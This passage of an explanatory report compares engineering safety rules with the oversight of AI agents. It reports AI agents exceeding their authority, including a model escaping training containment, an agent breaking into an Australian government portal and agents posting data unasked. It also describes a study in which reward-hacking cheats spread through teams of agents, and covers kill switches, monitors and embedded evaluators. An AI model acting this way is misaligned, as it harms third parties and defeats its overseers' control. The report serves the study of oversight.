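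The builders had assembled the block from factory-made concrete panels with weak joints. Once a wall panel was gone, nothing else could carry its load. Engineers call such a collapse disproportionate because the damage is far greater than the event that started it. The rules of the time didn't require designers to consider what would happen if a wall was lost.

A 1970 change to Britain's building regulations required designers of buildings with five or more storeys to show that removing any one supporting wall or column would cause only a limited area to collapse. If too much would collapse, that wall or column had to withstand a pressure of 34 kilonewtons per square metre, about 14 times the code's load for an office floor. Designers can also tie floors, walls and columns together so that the structure can bridge a gap. Under the current guidance for England, the loss of one support may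 bring down no more than 15 percent of a storey's floor area or 100 square metres, whichever is smaller, and the damage may spread no further than the adjacent storeys.

Under the removal rule, the designer assumes that a column has gone, whether because of gas, a truck or a mistake by the builders, and checks what is left. Nobody has to estimate the probability of an explosion, so the rule is useful for the events that a calculated failure probability leaves out. However, a building that can survive the loss of any one column may still fall if it loses three.

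### Nuclear power after Fukushima

A nuclear plant's design basis is the set of accidents and natural events it must withstand. The tsunami that hit Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 was about 14 metres high, more than twice the height in the plant's design basis. The earthquake that caused the tsunami had already cut off power from the grid, and the flood then disabled nearly all the backup generators. Three reactors melted down. The plant had more generators than it needed, but many were in basements, so one flood could disable them together.

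In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants to prepare for events beyond the design basis, and in 2019 it made the requirement a permanent rule. Operators had to assume that the plant had lost all alternating-current power and its normal way of getting rid of heat, whatever the cause. They had to keep the fuel cool in three stages: first with equipment already installed, then with portable pumps and generators stored on site, and finally with equipment brought from elsewhere. American plants share two depots for the off-site equipment, in Memphis and Phoenix.

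Like the British removal rule, this requirement assumes that something important has been lost, so it also covers causes that nobody has thought of. The refund agent's operator could similarly assume that the model has begun to make bad requests, for whatever reason, and ask who would notice, what would happen next and how much harm the agent could do before then.

### Noticing that conditions have changed

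Like Hawkins's self-driving vehicle, the refund agent needs a way to detect when its operating conditions no longer hold. Ordinary software can detect some of these changes, such as fare data that are an hour old, a tool that keeps returning errors, or refunds that have doubled since yesterday. These signals can give early warning, somewhat as a sagging beam does, if someone sets the alarm well below the point of serious harm. If refunds normally total $600,000 a day and the limit is $1 million, an alert at $800,000 gives staff some time to investigate.

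Unfamiliar requests are harder to detect. One common method converts each request into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, then flags requests whose numbers are far from those of the test requests. Even a good detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose one request in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90 percent of those but flags 2 percent of ordinary requests. Out of a million requests a day, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag about 20,000, so only about one alarm in 23 would be real.

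The agent could also judge its own uncertainty and abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or act. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system notices a gap in its reasoning and passes the case to a human. The agent should abstain when the expected cost of a mistake is higher than the cost of passing the case on. For example, if a wrong cancellation costs $2,000 and passing a case to a human costs $5, the agent should pass it on whenever the chance of a mistake is above 5/2,000, or one in 400.

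The agent's stated confidence would therefore have to be accurate at levels around 99.75 percent. To check this, the operator needs about 1,200 cases at that level of confidence with no mistakes, by the rule of three. Calibration alone is not enough, because the agent must also be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right.

Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a factual test called AA-Omniscience. When a model doesn't answer a question correctly, it has either guessed wrong or admitted that it didn't know. The "hallucination rate" is the share of these cases in which it guessed. The figures below come from two of the firm's posts, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

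| Model | Developer | Guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

These guessing rates apply only to questions a model doesn't know the answer to, so they are not overall error rates. Suppose two models each know the answers to 90 out of 100 customer questions. The one with a guessing rate of 59 percent would give about six wrong answers, and the one with a rate of 4 percent would usually give none. But a model that refused every question would have a guessing rate of zero, so the figure is useful only alongside accuracy. The test is also limited to facts, and a model that admits it doesn't know a date may still misread a request to cancel a trip.

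### Stopping halfway

Once the agent or its monitor notices a problem, the agent needs a safe state to move to. People can leave an overloaded floor and lock the door. A safe state is harder to reach for a car on a freeway, because stopping in a lane can cause the crash that the stop was meant to prevent. The car's safe state may be the shoulder or the next exit, and an airplane has no safe state until it lands.

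The refund agent is somewhere in between, because it can stop safely while looking up a fare but not always while changing a flight. If it cancels the old booking and stops before making the new one, the customer has no seat. The operator can have the agent secure the new seat first. Better still, ordinary software can treat both steps as a single transaction, which either completes or leaves the original booking untouched. This works inside one airline's database. If the trip also includes a hotel and a second airline, no single database controls all the steps, and the operator needs a plan for undoing each one separately.

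Stopping the agent completely also does harm when many customers need the service, such as after a storm, so the operator should first try removing only the agent's dangerous tools.

Handing over to a human works only if enough people are available. Suppose the agent passes on 2 percent of its million daily conversations, or 20,000, and the airlines have 500 staff who can each handle 96 a day, or 48,000 in total. If a storm raises the share to 10 percent, 100,000 customers need a human and more than half of them can't get one. The conditions that push an agent out of its envelope often affect thousands of conversations at once, so an operator that plans for average demand will have too few staff when those conditions occur. Nuclear operators face the same problem, which the shared depots help address. Airlines could similarly arrange to borrow trained staff, though they may all need them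 during the same storm.

### Limiting the damage

Detection and response take time, so the operator also has to limit what the agent can do in the meantime. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's and restricting its authority like an untrusted account's. The refund agent should have only the permissions its current task requires.

The operator can also make actions reversible. When the agent cancels a trip, the software could hold the seat for an hour and send the customer a message with an undo button. If nine out of ten customers whose trips were wrongly canceled press the button in time, the number of lost trips falls by a factor of ten without any improvement to the model. The drawback is that the airline can't resell the seat during that hour. The same method works for refunds if the operator holds the payment overnight.

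Some actions cannot be undone, so they need to be checked before an agent takes them. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents gathered freely available information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked to. No private information was involved, but if it had been, people who had read the post would still have known the information after the post was deleted.

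Rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, has a similar limit. The operator can replace a faulty model with last week's version in minutes. Restoring last week's booking database would undo the agent's wrong cancellations but also erase every legitimate booking made since then. The operator therefore needs a log of the agent's actions to reverse the bad ones individually.

Besides the daily cap on refunds, the operator can cap losses by customer or by software version. Suppose a new version wrongly cancels one trip in every 1,000 conversations. It would cancel 1,000 trips on its first day if it handled all the traffic, but only ten if the operator gave it 1 percent, and the staff might notice the fault before anyone expanded the rollout.

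An operator can test these measures with something like the British removal rule, by assuming that each part has failed in turn.

| Part assumed to have failed | What could happen | What still limits the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | The agent requests the worst action its tools allow | Caps on refunds and cancellations |
| Login check | An impostor uses the agent | Access to one customer's record per conversation |
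| Daily refund limit | Wrong refunds continue all day | The cap on each booking, and staff who watch the total |
| Booking database | The agent works from wrong fares and flights | Only the overall limits, because the other checks use the same database |

The last row is the most worrying. One fault misleads both the agent and the software that is supposed to catch its mistakes.

### Two checkers with the same blind spot

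Suppose two checkers examine every action that the agent proposes, and each misses 1 percent of the bad ones. If their errors are independent, both miss the same bad action with probability

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001,$$

or one in 10,000. In general, if each misses a share $p$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, both miss it with probability

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

| Correlation between the checkers' errors | Bad actions that both miss |
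|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 900 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to detect, but it doubles the failure rate. At a correlation of 0.5, the second checker catches only half of what the first one misses.

This can happen even if the checkers don't influence each other. Suppose 2 percent of bad actions are hard to recognise, and each checker misses half of those and none of the others. Each checker then misses 1 percent of all bad actions. A quarter of the hard cases get past both checkers, which is one in 200 of all bad actions. A third checker of the same kind would reduce this to one in 400. If the three checkers' errors were independent, it would be one in a million.

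Software engineers ran into this problem long before language models existed. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification, then ran a million tests on each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Pan and colleagues also cite recent experiments in which agents that ran on the same model often failed together.

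Using a second company's model as the checker should therefore help, but by less than the multiplication suggests. A different kind of checker would probably help more. For example, a short program that compares a refund with the fare doesn't read messages, so it can't misread a confusing one.

Common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail for the same reason, is also hard to rule out by testing. To show that two checkers together miss fewer than one bad action in 10,000, the operator needs to test them on about 30,000 realistic bad actions and find that at least one checker catches each.

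### Cheating that spreads

Agents that work in teams can also make one another less reliable. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six frontier models. The agents solved programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could still submit correct code or report the fault.

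Seven percent of agents broke the rule when working alone. In teams, a shared record showed each agent what its teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. As a rough illustration, if four agents each had an independent 7 percent chance of cheating, all four would cheat on about one in 42,000 problems. If the first agent had a 7 percent chance of cheating, its cheat was accepted, and each of the others then had a 94 percent chance of cheating, all four would cheat on about one in 17.

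Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer examined the code and approved only one cheat out of 172, but the rejected work stayed in a record that other agents could see. Of 172 agents, 59 cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labeled as rejected. Vaid suggests that agents may treat acceptance as permission, and that they may also learn a method that works from the record.

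Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours without acceptance labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12 percent.

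Other results suggest ways to contain the problem. In small teams without any acceptance label, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. With one warning, 12 did, and with two warnings, 2 did. Switching to a new agent also helped. Within a single conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39 percent cheated. An operator could therefore keep rejected work out of the shared record and restart agents between tasks.

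The choice of model mattered too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

The experiments don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. But they do show that a failure rate measured on single agents can greatly underestimate the rate for a team. The refund agent's operator should be especially careful about letting copies of the agent learn from one another's accepted refunds, since one mistake that gets accepted could become the normal procedure.

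### Waymo's closed lanes

Waymo's robotaxis failed in several different ways at the edge of their operating conditions in 2026. The simplest failure to diagnose happened on 20 April, when a car without passengers came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The fault was in the car's response. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down and drove on.

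Waymo changed the envelope that same day, before it had a final fix for the response. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was likely. This is a sensible stopgap, but it requires Waymo to predict where a flood may occur, whereas previously the car only had to detect the water in front of it.

Closed freeway lanes were a more persistent problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo concluded that its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The seven failures were hardly independent,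 because all the cars ran the same automated driving system.

Waymo restricted freeway driving, decided on a recall in June and sent new software to all 3,871 affected vehicles. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite corrective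 measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

The order covered only California, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo kept its cars running on city streets, falling back to a smaller envelope without closing the service. Before freeway rides resume, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

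Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes, which Waymo was still working to fix. The other concerns intersections where police direct traffic, and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the fix for this problem on 6 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

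| Event in 2026 | What went wrong | Part that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix ramp closures, April | The cars did not recognise the signs | Detection |
| Flooded road, 20 April | The car saw the water but only slowed down | Response |
| Bay Area construction, 18 May | The cars missed the construction zone, misjudged its priority, or both | Detection, response or both |
| Route 101 closure, 5 November | The cars entered a closed lane despite the earlier fix | Detection or response, with no cause published |
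| Police traffic break, 6 November | The car tried to pass the patrol vehicles | Probably response, with no cause published |
| Officer at an intersection | The car did not stay stopped after losing sight of the officer | Detection, then response |

In hindsight, Waymo's envelope was also wider than its evidence supported. Lane closures are a normal part of freeways, so a company that includes freeways in its operating conditions must be able to handle them. Waymo returned its cars to freeways in June after a software fix, but the fix did not stop them from entering closed lanes. None of the closed-lane events in the November recall involved a collision or an injury, and the cars' overall crash record remained good, but nobody could tell from that record whether the fix had worked. Federal investigators have a similar question about school buses, because most of the cars' illegal passes happened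 after Waymo said it had deployed a remedy.

### OpenAI's training pause

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from a training environment that was supposed to prevent it. The envelope was clear, but the barrier that enforced it had failed. *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026) reports that a monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and people began a review three minutes later, but they ended the training job only after two and a half hours. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) attributes part of the trouble to a failed kill switch.

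OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. Condon reports that this was its second halt in three months. Pausing is a better safe state for a training run than for a car on a freeway, because engineers can save the run and continue it later. The pause delays work and costs money, but it doesn't strand anyone.

OpenAI has since changed both the barrier and the response to a breach. It now runs frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. A central system can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

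An agent that takes one action every five seconds would take 1,800 actions in two and a half hours and seven in 35 seconds. But the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order to stop. If the alarm and the start of the review took 18 minutes, as they may have in September, the agent would take 216 actions before anyone could decide to stop it. The automatic stop is therefore the more important improvement for problems that software can recognise. Its false alarms also do little harm, since they only interrupt a training run. An automatic stop for Waymo's cars or the refund agent would need more care, because a false alarm would affect customers.

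A halt system can fail, and its operator may not find out until the system is needed. To show that its halt system meets level 2 of IEC 61508, which requires less than one failure in 100 uses, OpenAI would need to run about 300 drills without a failure, or one a day for ten months. The drills would also have to include difficult conditions, such as an overloaded network, because a real emergency may disable the halt system too.

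OpenAI wants to require structured safety documentation before any frontier training run continues. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as a goal the company is working toward. The paper acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee. When OpenAI announced the September pause, it said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

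## Who answers for failures, and how do standards learn from them?

A licensed engineer takes personal responsibility for a building's design, and if the building collapses, investigators usually publish what they learn. Nobody takes personal responsibility for an AI agent in the same way. At least one tribunal has held a company responsible for its chatbot's mistake, but the public still depends largely on developers to report what their agents do wrong.

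### Signatures and investigations

In the United States, a licensed engineer must normally seal the structural drawings for a large building. The engineer then answers for the design to a state licensing board as well as to the client.

On 17 July 1981 two walkways, one hung directly below the other, fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. In the original design, both hung from the same long rods, which ran from the ceiling to the lower walkway. The steel fabricator proposed two shorter sets of rods instead, with the second set hanging the lower walkway from the upper one. This change doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections, and they failed.

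The National Bureau of Standards found that even the original connection would have had only about 60 percent of the strength the city's code required. The engineers had approved the fabricator's drawings without checking the new connection, and argued that fabricators customarily designed such details. Missouri revoked the licences of two of them. The American Society of Civil Engineers later made clear that the structural engineer is responsible for the safety of the whole design, including its connections. The code's strength requirement had been adequate, so the lesson was about who had to check that the design met it.

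Other investigations have exposed weaknesses in the codes themselves. In his retrospective for NIST, Ellingwood lists several from the 1970s, including one into the snow and rain that preceded the 1978 collapse of the Hartford Civic Arena roof. These investigations helped justify the 1980 load criteria, although he doesn't trace any single rule to Hartford. He adds that structural engineers usually learn from their mistakes in public, which makes many of them uncomfortable.

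Confidential schemes, such as the Dutch one described earlier, collect mistakes that people caught before anything collapsed. Committees can use both kinds of evidence when they revise the codes. The American load standard has recently been updated every six years.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Responsibility is harder to assign when someone uses a product outside its stated conditions. The EU's AI Act starts from a system's *intended purpose*, the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. This purpose includes the conditions of use, so it resembles a design envelope with legal force.

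For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the provider must also assess *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. The company that deploys the system must follow the instructions. A deploying company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

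The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but the distinction between intended and foreseeable use is still useful. An airline may intend its agent to discuss only bookings, yet it can easily foresee that a passenger will ask whether it is safe to fly after surgery. Under the Act's approach to high-risk systems, a provider would have to consider that question even if the instructions exclude medical advice.

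### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said a customer could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the answer linked to a page that explained this.

Air Canada refused the refund and argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that the chatbot was, in effect, a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, the tribunal rejected this argument and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It reasoned that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

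Pan and colleagues classify the error as a fault in a technical component. The tribunal could rule against the airline without finding that fault, because the airline had failed to take reasonable care to ensure its answers were accurate. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and this one concerned wrong information rather than an action taken by an agent, such as canceling a trip or moving money.

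### Would a published envelope protect users?

Suppose the airline publishes a promise that its agent will never cancel a trip without the customer's confirmation. If the agent does so anyway, the passenger can point to the broken promise and doesn't have to explain how a language model works. Regulators could hold the airline to its promise, and airlines choosing between suppliers could compare their promises.

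But the airline would write the envelope, and it could make the conditions so narrow that nearly every failure fell outside them. For example, it could tell customers to check every answer against the fare rules. Air Canada's correct web page would have had much the same effect if the tribunal had accepted it as a defence. Customers also can't see where the agent's abilities end. Unlike a driver who can see snow, they can't tell which wording will confuse the model.

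If customers have to enforce the envelope's boundary, publishing the envelope mostly shifts blame to them. The airline could instead accept responsibility for every request its agent acts on, inside the envelope or not. It would then lose business if it drew the envelope too narrowly, because the agent would have to turn away customers whose requests fell outside it, and it would pay for failures if it drew the envelope too widely. The rule would need an exception for fraud, such as a forged death certificate.

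### OpenAI's published cases

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Outside researchers then found that OpenAI's agents had been using a German coding wiki since mid-May and had made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI had known about this activity but hadn't disclosed it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company explained that the case was similar to ones it had already shared.

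*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the disclosure procedure that OpenAI announced on 16 September. Any employee can flag a suspected case for review. OpenAI says it will report straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which generally involve other organisations, take longer. Employees who want a case disclosed can appeal to senior leadership if they are overruled. The procedure is voluntary, as Forlini (2026) points out in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, so OpenAI can still keep cases to itself.

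By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after the site had blocked it. An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct, which can teach a model to repeat what it did. On 26 June another model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online, and OpenAI discovered this in September.

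### The Medicare breach

The slowest notification known in detail concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed, as shown in emails and texts released by the Australian parliament.

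| Event in 2026 | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia notices the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Services Australia confirms the weakness | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | About 19 September | About 92 |

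OpenAI sent its email to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. The government then took several more days to tell its own senior officials. But OpenAI caused most of the delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). He also said that nobody believed the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

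OpenAI has said that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the company has signed the EU's code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. The code may not cover the Australian case, but five days from 12 August would have been 17 August, more than three weeks before the email. The deadline would not have applied during the first 54 days, because it starts when a company becomes aware of a breach. A company that monitors its agents poorly can therefore comply with the code while failing to detect most of their failures.

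### Why 19 cases are not a failure rate

Besides leaving out exposure, incident collections miss failures that nobody detects or publishes. The number of published failures is roughly

$$N = \lambda\,E\,d\,r,$$

where $\lambda$ is the failure rate, $E$ the exposure, $d$ the share of failures that someone detects and $r$ the share of those that become public. Only $N$ is usually known. If it rises from 10 to 20 while agents do four times as much work, and $d$ and $r$ stay the same, the failure rate has halved. If $N$ doubles only because better monitoring has doubled $d$, the failure rate hasn't changed.

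OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions" of test and training runs. A failure rate based on the 19 cases it published would mean very little, even if it looked excellent. With two billion runs, for example, the rate would be about one in 100 million. But one case covers 27 occasions on which a model wrote itself instructions to ignore its normal limits, and OpenAI chose which cases to publish. Fortune (2026) also reports that outside researchers found traces of OpenAI's agents on other websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher.

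Independent collections have similar problems. The OECD's monitor, which works from news reports, covers several breaches at different companies in a single entry, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026). METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents. Of the 24 that came from public documents, 21 were in Anthropic's reports on its own models and three were in an OpenAI blog post. This may mean only that Anthropic published more detail, and ranking companies by these counts would put the company that disclosed the most at a disadvantage.

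The records still help investigators find causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and operators keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. For the refund agent, the log should show which model version canceled a trip, what the booking database returned and which checks approved the action. If the airline also published how many conversations the agent had handled, and how many of them staff had reviewed, outsiders could begin to estimate a failure rate.

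### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testing of a finished product would not have revealed the Medicare breach, because the agent was internal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same argument about the Hugging Face incident, which arose long before outside testing usually takes place. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its models.

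In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR nearly the same access as its own risk staff, with company laptops, office space and internal tools. METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Anthropic can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model design, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess.

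OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by four organisations: Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Their access is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will examine whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

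OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) finds the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion. Apollo can say so because it negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work publicly.

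These evaluators have less power than a building department, which can refuse a permit. They can publish a warning, but the company still decides whether to continue. They also work at the company's invitation, so they could lose their access if they write a critical report.

### Standards for agents

NIST, the successor to the National Bureau of Standards, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. In 2026 it released a draft method for evaluating AI systems, which Pan and colleagues summarise in four stages: state the objectives, build tests for the setting, measure, and question the evidence. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation began an initiative on agent standards in February, emphasising security and letting agents work with one another's systems.

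This work could help an airline test its refund agent, but it doesn't establish how many wrong cancellations are acceptable. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set an acceptable failure rate either. A company can be certified under it for how it manages AI, but the certificate doesn't show how often any particular agent fails.

### Insurance

Insurers need failure rates to set premiums. Suppose a serious failure costs 2,000 dollars and the refund agent handles 365 million tasks a year. At one failure in 10 million tasks, the expected loss is 73,000 dollars a year. At one in 100,000, it is 7.3 million dollars. A test of 300,000 tasks with no failures is consistent with both rates, so the insurer would have to charge more to cover the uncertainty or ask for better records.

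Shared causes make the problem worse. Car accidents are mostly independent, so an insurer with many customers can predict its yearly losses fairly well. But if 50 airlines use the same model, one faulty update could produce claims from all of them on the same day.

Some insurers have entered the market anyway. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from AI systems that perform worse than they did in an initial assessment. A chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95 to 85 percent might qualify. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. Other insurers are retreating. Since January 2026 American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies, so an airline's existing insurance may not cover its agent.

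### Bills before Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI models, none of which is law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in force.

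Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closer to a building permit, since it would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That approval would come too late to prevent failures like the Medicare breach, which happened during internal use.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies without the invitation that current evaluators need. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Services Australia, which had no contract with OpenAI for that research and never agreed to the test, seems to be the kind of victim this rule is meant to protect. A passenger who loses a trip is a harder case, because the airline chose the agent's tools and the developer may never have seen them. Most of the draft's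 measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months.
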